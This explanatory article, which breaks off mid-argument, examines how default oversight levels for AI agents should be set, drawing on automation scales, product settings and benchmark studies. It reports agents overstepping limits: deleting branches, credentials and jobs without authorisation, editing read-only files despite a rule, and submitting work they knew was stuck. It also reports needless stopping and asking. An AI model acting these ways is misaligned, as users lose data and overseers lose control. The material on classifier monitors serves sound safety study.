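# Default oversight levels for AI systems that cannot judge how much human supervision they need

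## What are oversight levels, and what is a default?

An AI agent is a software system that combines one or more AI models with tools for taking actions, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages or changing a machine's settings. An oversight level is how closely a person supervises a given action. The person can approve the action before it happens, monitor it as it happens, or review it afterwards. Approval is the strongest form of oversight, because the agent can't act until a person consents. Monitoring and review are weaker, because the action goes ahead and a person has to catch any mistake during or after it.

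Rules set the oversight level for some actions in advance. An agent can usually read a file without anyone's approval, but it nearly always needs approval to delete a customer database. No list of rules covers everything an agent might try, however. A default is the oversight level that applies when nothing has determined which level an action needs.

### One request at three levels

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works directly in a programmer's files and command line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep branches on their own machines, and a team also keeps a common set on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server,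 wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Under approval, the agent gets as far as the list, then shows the user the delete command and waits. Passing a decision to a person and waiting for the answer is called escalation. Here it lets the user reply "no, just the ones on my laptop", so the misunderstanding wastes only the time it took to read the question. The user faces this delay even when the agent understood the request correctly.

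Under monitoring, the agent starts deleting while the user watches its commands and can stop it. How much this protects the user depends on how fast the agent deletes. A user who notices the first wrong name can save the rest if the agent removes the branches one at a time, but if it sends one command for all of them, the deletion may be over before the user has finished reading the command.

Under review, the agent deletes the branches and leaves a record, which the user reads hours or days later. This works well when an action is easy to reverse. Claude Code has a mode for people who would rather review file edits afterwards than approve each one, and Anthropic recommends it to users who want to inspect the changes in their editor or by comparing the old and new versions. A bad edit does little harm there because the earlier version still exists. For deleted branches, the record lists what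 was deleted and when, but recovering the work depends on whether a colleague still has a copy.

The reviewer is the person who approves, monitors or checks. When a second AI model does this instead, it is an automated reviewer.

### Misses and false alarms

Oversight fails in two directions. A miss is a harmful action that the oversight lets through, such as the deletion of a branch that held a colleague's unfinished work. A false alarm is a harmless action that the oversight stops or sends to a person, such as a request to confirm the deletion of branches that everyone on the team had forgotten. Engineers often call these false negatives and false positives. Anthropic measures them as two rates:

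- miss rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions
- false-alarm rate = harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions

Miss rates and false-alarm rates have different denominators, so they are easy to misread side by side. In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, under a check with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The check lets 2 harmful actions through and stops about 50 harmless ones, so only 8 of the roughly 58 actions it stops are harmful. False alarms far outnumber misses despite their lower rate because most of the agent's actions are harmless.

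The oversight levels differ in how they trade false alarms against misses. If every action requires approval, every harmless action is a false alarm, and misses occur only when the reviewer approves something they should have refused. This does happen, partly because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Letting every action proceed and reviewing the record later produces no false alarms, but every harmful action is a miss, although a quick reviewer may still limit the damage. Monitoring falls somewhere between, depending on how fast the reviewer can react.

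### Scales of automation

Engineers were grading how work is divided between people and machines long before coding agents existed. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. The scale has ten levels and measures how a person and a computer share a single decision. The table below uses the condensed descriptions reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), and the right-hand column relates them to the three oversight levels.

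| Level | What the computer does | Nearest oversight level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None: the person does the work |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one suggestion | None: the person still decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Between approval and monitoring |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Review |
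| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Review, if the person thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Review at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | None |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for defaults. At both levels the person hears of the action beforehand and can prevent it, but if the person does not respond, the action goes ahead only at level 6.

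Johnson and colleagues object that later designers applied the scale to whole jobs and whole machines, although Sheridan and Verplank's original table was titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan himself later remarked that the descriptions had "been taken more seriously than were expected". An AI agent's oversight level likewise belongs to an action, since the same agent can list branches unsupervised and still need consent to delete one. The critics also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the computer may have more power than its low number on the scale suggests. When an agent asks "Delete these 12 stale branches?", it has already classified the branches as stale, and a user who approves the list may never see how.

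Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four, each measuring how much of one function the machine performs. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the branch case, the functions are listing the branches, working out which are old, choosing which to remove, and running the delete command. A designer can let the agent do the first three and require approval only for the last.

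*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more recent scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts all five levels.

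The approver comes fourth of five, close to the autonomous end, even though approval can sound strict. This is because the scale describes an agent's whole way of working, and an agent at this level asks about selected actions only. Someone or something has to select those actions, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, since it may be hard to determine which actions are consequential. They insist that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each step. Defaults are also design decisions, which someone has to make however capable the model is.

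### Three meanings of "default"

People use "default" to mean three things, and confusing them causes trouble. The starting setting is how a product behaves before anyone changes it. The fallback is the oversight level for an action that no rule or judgement has classified. The timeout action is what the system does when it has asked a person and nobody replies.

All three kinds of default appear in HiveMQ's industrial data platform, launched in September 2026, on which manufacturers can run agents that act on data from the factory floor. *Set Human Oversight* (HiveMQ, 2026), a page of the product manual, describes three "lanes" for an agent's actions. In the Autonomous lane, the agent acts alone. In the Supervised lane, it submits the action to a person and waits for a limited time. In the Controlled lane, it needs explicit approval. Under the starting setting, a new agent executes every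 action immediately without requesting approval. The fallback is a setting called "Default lane", which covers every action that the customer has not routed elsewhere. The built-in timeout action is "Continue", so after five minutes without a reply, the agent proceeds as if a person had approved.

These settings can conflict. A plant manager who picks Supervised as the default lane may believe that unclassified actions now need someone's approval. But unless the manager also changes the timeout action, an unclassified action still runs if nobody answers within five minutes.

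From here on, "default" on its own means the fallback, which is the main subject of what follows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design with a strong fallback, called *approval gate*, for agents that act on the real world. The system checks each action first against rules that forbid actions, then against rules that allow them, and sends any action that neither set covers to a person. For example, if neither set mentions deleting branches on a shared server, the system sends the deletion to a person. A system with the opposite fallback would carry out the deletion and record it.

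Starting settings matter too, because a user who never opens the settings page keeps them, and they differ a lot between current products. A new HiveMQ agent acts without approval, while Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic called this setting purposefully conservative and safe, but conceded that a user could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company was moving most users to a different starting setting, in which an automated reviewer checks actions in the person's place. The old mode is now called Manual. Its value in the configuration files is still "default", although new interactive sessions no longer start in it.

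The two companies may differ partly because of who is available to respond. A programmer using Claude Code is often at the keyboard, whereas a factory agent may run through the night, and HiveMQ warns that a Controlled lane works only when someone responds. Even if that explains the choice, it doesn't make it safe. HiveMQ's guidance puts stopping a production line and deleting records in the Controlled lane, but this has no effect until a customer configures the agent to follow it.

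A default can also set different rules for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents start at a middle setting called "approve". They can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking, but they must ask before making riskier writes or submitting a workflow, the chain of computing jobs that makes up an analysis.

### Not knowing what to do and not knowing who decides

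An agent may hesitate over the branches because it does not know what to do, for instance if it cannot tell which branches count as old. It may also hesitate because it does not know who should decide, if it cannot tell whether the user's request gives it permission to delete anything on the shared server.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates asking for authorisation from requesting information. It gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for authorisation, request information or refuse. The prompt tells the model not to request information merely as a way of seeking permission.

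Each can occur without the other. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The user had clearly given permission to cancel one of their own jobs, but the agent didn't know which one. It picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it. A wrong guess could have hit someone else's job, so a factual error can quickly lead to an action that nobody authorised. Conversely, the agent might find exactly eleven branches on the server, all of them finished and untouched for a year, and have the correct command ready. It would know what a clean-up involved, but not whether this user was allowed to order one on a server that the whole team shares, or whether the user meant to.

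The remedies differ as well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that lack some requirement of their task and can search existing records for it or ask a person. Meanwhile, they can continue with other parts of the work, and they withdraw the question if the search succeeds first. Searching rarely resolves a missing permission. Unless the records happen to contain a standing authorisation, the agent can learn more about the branches by searching further, but not whether it may delete them.

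The instruction "Clean up old branches" leaves both questions open, and an answer to one can look like an answer to the other. Suppose the agent asks what counts as old, and the user types "anything untouched since March". The agent now has a cutoff date, but the user still hasn't said anything about the shared server.

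## Why might a system be unable to tell how much supervision it needs?

There are four main reasons. The instruction may not make clear what it authorises, the consequences of the action may be unknown, people may disagree about how risky the action is, and the system may misjudge its own reliability. A single request to clean up old branches can involve all four, but they have different remedies.

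### Unclear authorisation

People give agents tasks but rarely list which commands they may run. In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes this as a mismatch of levels. A user authorises a task, the agent carries out individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. Huang cites an Amazon coding tool that engineers had authorised to help them with code. It deleted and recreated a cloud environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. By Huang's account, nobody had authorised the tool to decide that this was the right fix.

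Anthropic met the same problem in Claude Code's automated reviewer, a classifier that either allows or blocks an action. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. One such phrase was "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project. Cleaning it up could mean rewording its description or force-pushing, which overwrites the version history on the server, but the user had not mentioned force-pushing. The classifier also tended to treat one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission.

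Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't say how many misses it examined. Its collection of real dangerous actions held only 52. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a classifier can identify a force-push as dangerous from the command itself, but permission depends on what the user had in mind.

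*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 76 harmless tasks, each written in two versions that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user consented to. Removing the block raised the share of runs in which the agent did something outside that scope from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The agents overstepped more often when they had to infer the boundary than when it was stated. The general size of the effect is unclear, because the researchers picked these tasks by hand, and when they varied several other features of the tasks at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

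A question like "can we fix this?" is ambiguous because it may be a polite request or only a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions midway, then had one model continue as the user and another as the agent. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 treated the questions as instructions in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Anthropic's classifier has a written rule for such cases that treats "can we fix this?" as only a question.

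In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Someone might have locked it on purpose, or its permissions might have been wrong. The three models treated the error as a fault and tried to get past it in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. The researchers then added a project rule against editing read-only files. That was enough to stop GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from trying in any session, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13. Kimi K3's remaining attempts are a different kind of failure, because it had been given a rule against editing the file and didn't follow it.

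### Unknown consequences

Clear permission doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what the action will affect. Anthropic lists "honest mistakes" among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. An agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. If a user says "delete the test database", they have authorised the deletion, but how much oversight it needs depends on whether anyone else relies on that database. The agent may not know that, and the user may not either.

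In an illustration by Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy up a folder with five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the illustration deleted the credentials. An agent that looks only at the folder can't tell whether another copy exists elsewhere.

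The agent can often look up a missing fact, such as who created a branch or when somebody last connected to a database. The search may still miss a colleague who uses the database once a quarter. More seriously, an agent searches only if it suspects there is something to find. If it is sure the database is a private test copy, a default meant for uncertain cases does not apply.

### Disagreement about risk

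Even when the permission and the facts are clear, people may disagree about whether an action needs approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tried to measure this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. They included installing a software package, deploying to a test environment, and commands that disguised a mass deletion. In place of human raters, Turan had a language model adopt three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each persona labelled every action as safe, in need of approval, or one to block.

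Turan reports their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave an action the same label, averaged over all actions. Chance agreement is the share that would match if raters assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. If, for example, pairs of raters agree 70% of the time and chance alone would give 37%, kappa is 0.33 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.52. Their agreement is then about halfway between chance and perfect, which researchers usually call moderate.

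Turan also calculated kappa for each pair of raters. It was 0.71 between the cautious and compliance personas, but the pragmatic persona's kappa was only 0.42 with the cautious one and 0.47 with the compliance one. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so most of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate.

These numbers are weak evidence about how much people would disagree. Turan told the personas to differ in their attitude to risk, which built in some of the disagreement, and a set with fewer hard cases would probably have produced more agreement. Turan presents the personas as a stand-in for human raters and lists a study with real ones as future work. The result does show why a system can't simply look up the correct oversight level. Turan's reference labels were one author's judgements, and the personas' majority view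 matched them only 74% of the time.

Turan limits the argument to matters with no objective answer. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so it can check its reviewers and software against the facts. Nobody later learns whether installing a package needed approval. More information won't settle that question, but a team can settle it by agreeing on how much risk it accepts, so that the agent no longer has to guess whose attitude to risk applies.

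### Misjudged reliability

An action also needs closer supervision when the agent is more likely to get it wrong. An agent could estimate that likelihood itself and escalate to a person when its confidence is low. Several studies have tested whether models can make such estimates, mostly by asking them to predict whether they will complete a programming task.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. In the second, the researchers offered each model a series of nine jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could do about half of them.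 Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more jobs after failing, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they chose worse than they could have. An agent with a sensible threshold for escalation could fail in the same way, because it would not escalate an action that it wrongly rated as safe.

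In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 harder programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

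The reviewing agents were also poor at telling good work from bad. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt, they would rate the successful one higher about 58% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, where guessing would give 50%. This makes their overconfidence harder to correct. If a model's estimates ran 40 points too high on average, subtracting 40 from each would fix the average but would not make the estimates any better at separating successes from failures.

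Working through a task doesn't reliably help a model judge whether it will succeed. In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models worked through long programming tasks and estimated their chance of success again after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The models and tasks differed, which may explain the conflicting results. Opus 4.5's growing doubt was still of little use, because its confidence fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed.

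A more recent test suggests the problem persists. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks, asking each to estimate its success before it started. All were overconfident, by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 38 (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, these two margins grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell.

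These studies measure the chance of failing at a task, which isn't the same as the chance of doing harm. Most failed code does no damage if somebody tests it before use. Benchmarks that test whether agents stop or ask at the right moment are more relevant to oversight.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several pieces of essential information in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of these gaps. Most gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, but only 11% when it could see nothing but the task description.

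| Model | Database tasks: gaps it asked about | Database tasks: questions that were relevant | Software tasks: gaps it asked about | Software tasks: questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

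Most of the agents asked about too few of the gaps in their information and also asked needless questions. GPT-5.3-Codex did not ask about 86% of the gaps in the database tasks, and nearly half of the questions it did ask were irrelevant. These failures lowered success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing.

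A model can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. Trinh and colleagues classified some of the failures as alignment failures, and in 45% of Claude's, the model had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. It got better at asking questions, even in the type of task it hadn't trained on.

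Every task in HiL-Bench contained gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents stop when nothing is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the agent should carry out and a second version with a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

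These averages don't directly measure how often agents ask too much or too little. Agents failed 19.4% of the tasks where they should have acted, but some of those failures were ordinary mistakes, so they stopped needlessly in at most 19.4% of those tasks. They also went ahead when they shouldn't have in about 22% of runs. In another 18%, they didn't take the action but neither refused nor asked, so a user wouldn't know that anything needed attention.

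Agents refused or asked about as often when an action would change something (63% of cases) as when the task only called for a report (62%). Missing information did not explain all the failures. Where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

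### The regress

All four causes leave the system to judge how much oversight it needs, and that judgement can be wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that deleting a branch needs nobody's approval. It has then also skipped the review that would have caught the error. Having someone check the decision seems sensible, but the system must then decide how closely to check it, and that judgement is just as open to error. Checking that judgement raises the same problem, and so on without end.

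The agent can't solve this problem by asking a person whether it needs approval. To answer properly, the person has to look at the proposed deletion and consider what might go wrong. That is the same work as approving the deletion, so asking the question is already an escalation.

Developers can instead add a separate judge, an automated reviewer that decides which actions need a person. This may well reduce errors, but the judge will also meet cases it can't classify, and something has to determine what happens to those. Anthropic's classifier misreads consent, as described above. To avoid all misses on the 125 hard actions, Turan's automated reviewer had to send nearly every safe one to a person as well. Adding more judges doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues compared the predictions their three models made before starting work. In 87% of cases, all three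 agreed on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

Reviewing agents can still be useful. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs, the share of failed attempts that received a confident rating fell from 72% to 45%, though that 45% would still need another check.

A fixed default ends the regress because applying it requires no judgement about the case at hand. Anthropic uses a simple stop of this kind in Claude Code. The software counts the actions that the classifier blocks, and after three in a row or twenty in one session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

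Other rules look fixed but still depend on judgement. Anthropic also tells its classifier that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is a strong default, but the classifier still has to judge whether the user has said otherwise, which is where it tends to go wrong. A rule leaves less room for this error if it depends on something software can check directly, such as which server a command will affect.

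The default's trigger matters for the same reason. If the default applies only when the agent reports that it is unsure, an overconfident agent will seldom trigger it. The approval gate described earlier avoids this because it sends an action to a person whenever no rule matches, however confident the agent is. Results from Qu and colleagues suggest that controls outside the model can make a large difference. Across their full set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 went beyond what the user had authorised in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks disabled. In OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before it continues, the same model did so in 1.1% of runs. The two products differ in other ways, and the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, so stopping to ask may not explain the whole gap.

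Somebody still has to choose the default and can choose badly, but they make the choice once, in advance, with time to examine it and a chance to revise it later. The need to end the regress doesn't determine which default they should choose. A rule that sends every unclassified deletion to a person would end the regress, and so would a rule that allows every unclassified deletion and keeps a record.

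## When is it worth asking a person?

A strong default and a weak one both end the regress, so whoever sets the default needs some other basis for choosing. The usual basis is expected cost. One works out what each default would cost on average over the actions it will govern, and takes the cheaper. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is harmful.
- H is the harm it does if nothing stops it.
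- r is the reviewer's catch rate, the chance that a person who is asked stops a harmful action.
- m is the chance that weaker oversight stops or reverses the harm.
- k is the cost of asking, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay to the work.

H and k have to be in the same unit, such as money or hours of work.

### The threshold

If the agent asks, the review costs k whatever the answer. The action is harmful with probability p, and the reviewer then fails to stop it with probability 1 − r:

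cost of asking = k + p(1 − r)H

If the agent goes ahead, nobody spends time on a review, and the harm stands unless weaker oversight stops or reverses it:

cost of going ahead = p(1 − m)H

Asking is better when the first cost is lower than the second. Subtracting p(1 − r)H from both sides leaves

k < pH(r − m)

The right-hand side is the harm that asking prevents beyond what weaker oversight would have prevented anyway. If r is greater than m, dividing by H(r − m) gives the threshold:

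ask when p > k ÷ (H(r − m))

If r is no greater than m, the right-hand side of the earlier line is zero or negative, and asking is never worthwhile, however likely or severe the harm. For example, a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds nothing if a nightly backup would have restored the branches.

That last result assumes that nobody checks an action again after a person approves it. If monitoring and later review continue after approval and catch the same share m of whatever the reviewer let through, asking prevents pHr(1 − m) of harm, which is positive even for a poor reviewer.

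The cost k has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* separately counts interrupting the person, the time the person takes to answer, and every period in which the task stays unfinished. An agent with other work to do can ask early and continue with that work, so the answer may arrive before the wait holds up the task.

H is harder to estimate. Anthropic graded the severity of flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. A scale like this ranks harms, but its scores can't be used as values of H, because a 10 might be thousands of times as harmful as a 7.

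### Three cases

The table applies the formula with k = 5 throughout. The numbers are invented, except for the catch rate of 13.6%, which comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers. The last column shows how much asking saves per action, on average, when 1 action in 100 is harmful.

| Case | H | r | m | Threshold | Saving per action at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, attentive reviewer | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0008 (1 in 1,200) | 55 |
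| Minor harm, attentive reviewer | 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 (1 in 6) | −4.7 |
| Severe harm, inattentive reviewer | 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.05 | 0.006 (1 in 172) | 3.6 |

Cutting the harm by a factor of 200, from 10,000 to 50, raised the chance of harm above which the agent should ask by the same factor. If a branch holds a colleague's only copy of months of work, the agent should ask before deleting it, even if it is 99.8% sure the branch is dead. If the branch holds an hour's work, the agent should delete it without asking unless the chance of harm is above about one in six.

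In the third case the harm is severe again, but the reviewer catches far less of it. The gap between r and m shrinks from 0.6 to 0.086, so the threshold is about seven times as high as in the first case. Asking is still worthwhile at p = 0.01, but it has lost most of its value. The result also depends on the lower value of m. If weaker oversight had still stopped or reversed a fifth of the harm, it would have outperformed the reviewer, and asking would never have been worthwhile.

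The threshold has to change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberately limited systems, calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system mis-built if nobody can adjust its escalation threshold as the stakes change. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a given threshold assumes the harm to be. If a team picks a threshold of 1% by feel and r − m is 0.6, it is treating the harm as about 167 times as bad as asking a question.

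The penalties a study assigns to mistakes can decide its result in advance. In his study of 125 coding-agent actions, Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that deserved blocking at 50 and the penalty for a false alarm at 1. If every action either deserved blocking or needed no escalation, escalating would be the better choice whenever the probability that an action deserved blocking was above about 2%. A quarter of Turan's deliberately hard actions deserved blocking, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed the result.

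A default governs a whole class of actions that the system cannot tell apart. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through this case. If harms and review burdens add up across actions, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the burden of a review, and otherwise to review none. Reviewing only some of them makes sense when errors build on earlier unreviewed errors, so that each additional unreviewed action is riskier than the last. In the book's example, the harm per action is a third of the burden of a review, and it is best to review about a fifth of the actions.

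A single default is a poor policy for a class that mixes trivial and severe actions. Take 100 unclassified deletions, each with p = 0.01 and an attentive reviewer. H is 50 for 99 of them and 10,000 for the other. Asking about all 100 costs 500 and prevents about 90 of expected harm, so a single default should let them all through. Asking about only the severe one costs 5 and prevents 60 of expected harm. The team therefore does better with separate defaults, for instance for branches on the shared server and branches on the user's own machine.

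### Reviewers who refuse safe actions

The formula leaves out a cost. A reviewer can refuse a harmless action, and the user then loses whatever the action was worth. Let f be the chance that this happens when the action is harmless, and B the value lost. Asking now costs an extra (1 − p)fB, and the threshold becomes

ask when p > (k + fB) ÷ (H(r − m) + fB)

How much this matters depends on f, and the available figures for f differ widely. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or block agents' commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build output 45% of the time. With f = 0.45 and B = 10, the threshold for minor harm rises from 0.17 to about 0.28. But the players were looking for threats, because the game was about them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission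 requests, and f = 0.03 would raise the threshold only to about 0.175.

A reviewer's f and r usually rise together, because someone who refuses readily will also stop more harmful actions. Combining a suspicious reviewer's r with a relaxed reviewer's f would be a mistake.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The threshold comes from work on character recognition. Chow (1957) designed a recognition system by assigning weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow (1970) is the usual reference for what researchers now call the reject option. Under Chow's rule, as stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the fixed penalty for rejecting. The threshold above reduces to this rule when the reviewer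 is perfect (r = 1) and weaker oversight achieves nothing (m = 0), so that the agent asks whenever pH exceeds k.

A system using such a rule only needs to determine which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, above which it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But even this can be harder to determine when the threshold is very low. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,200, one would need a record of about 3,600 similar deletions with no harmful ones.

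Chow's classifier rejects cases in the middle, where either answer might be wrong, whereas the threshold above sends everything beyond a certain risk to a person. They differ because the agent so far could only act or ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) adds a third option, doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was middling, and acted if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds by comparing the expected value of the three options.

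A coding agent can also drop an action. If the clean-up is worth B = 100, dropping it has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p). With severe harm and an attentive reviewer, asking has the lowest expected loss only while p is between 0.0008 and about 0.045. Above that, the agent should leave the branches alone, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions would let too many through. With a perfect reviewer, asking would remain the best choice up to p = 0.95. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's analysis doesn't account for a user who replies late or never. When waiting causes large losses, comparing the options once is no longer enough.

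Chow's rule treats the penalty for rejecting a case as constant, which assumes that whoever takes over is equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop that assumption and call the result learning to defer. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected error is constant. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on one rare type. If the doctor is even worse at that type, the model should make the diagnosis itself, even when it is uncertain. Later work such as *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a single system that can output "defer" as well as the ordinary labels.

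For an agent, r therefore depends on the kind of action as well as the person. A programmer may be good at spotting a wrong branch name but very bad at spotting a deletion hidden inside an encoded command. Showing that programmer the encoded command achieves less than showing them the branch name, even though the command is more alarming.

### When p itself is uncertain

In the cases that a default has to cover, nobody knows p. With the costs used so far, not knowing the risk doesn't mean that a system should ask a person just to be safe.

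Suppose one agent has long records showing that 1 in 100 deletions of this kind does harm. Another has no records, and thinks it equally likely that none of them do harm or that 2 in 100 do. To find its expected cost of asking, the second agent averages over the two possibilities:

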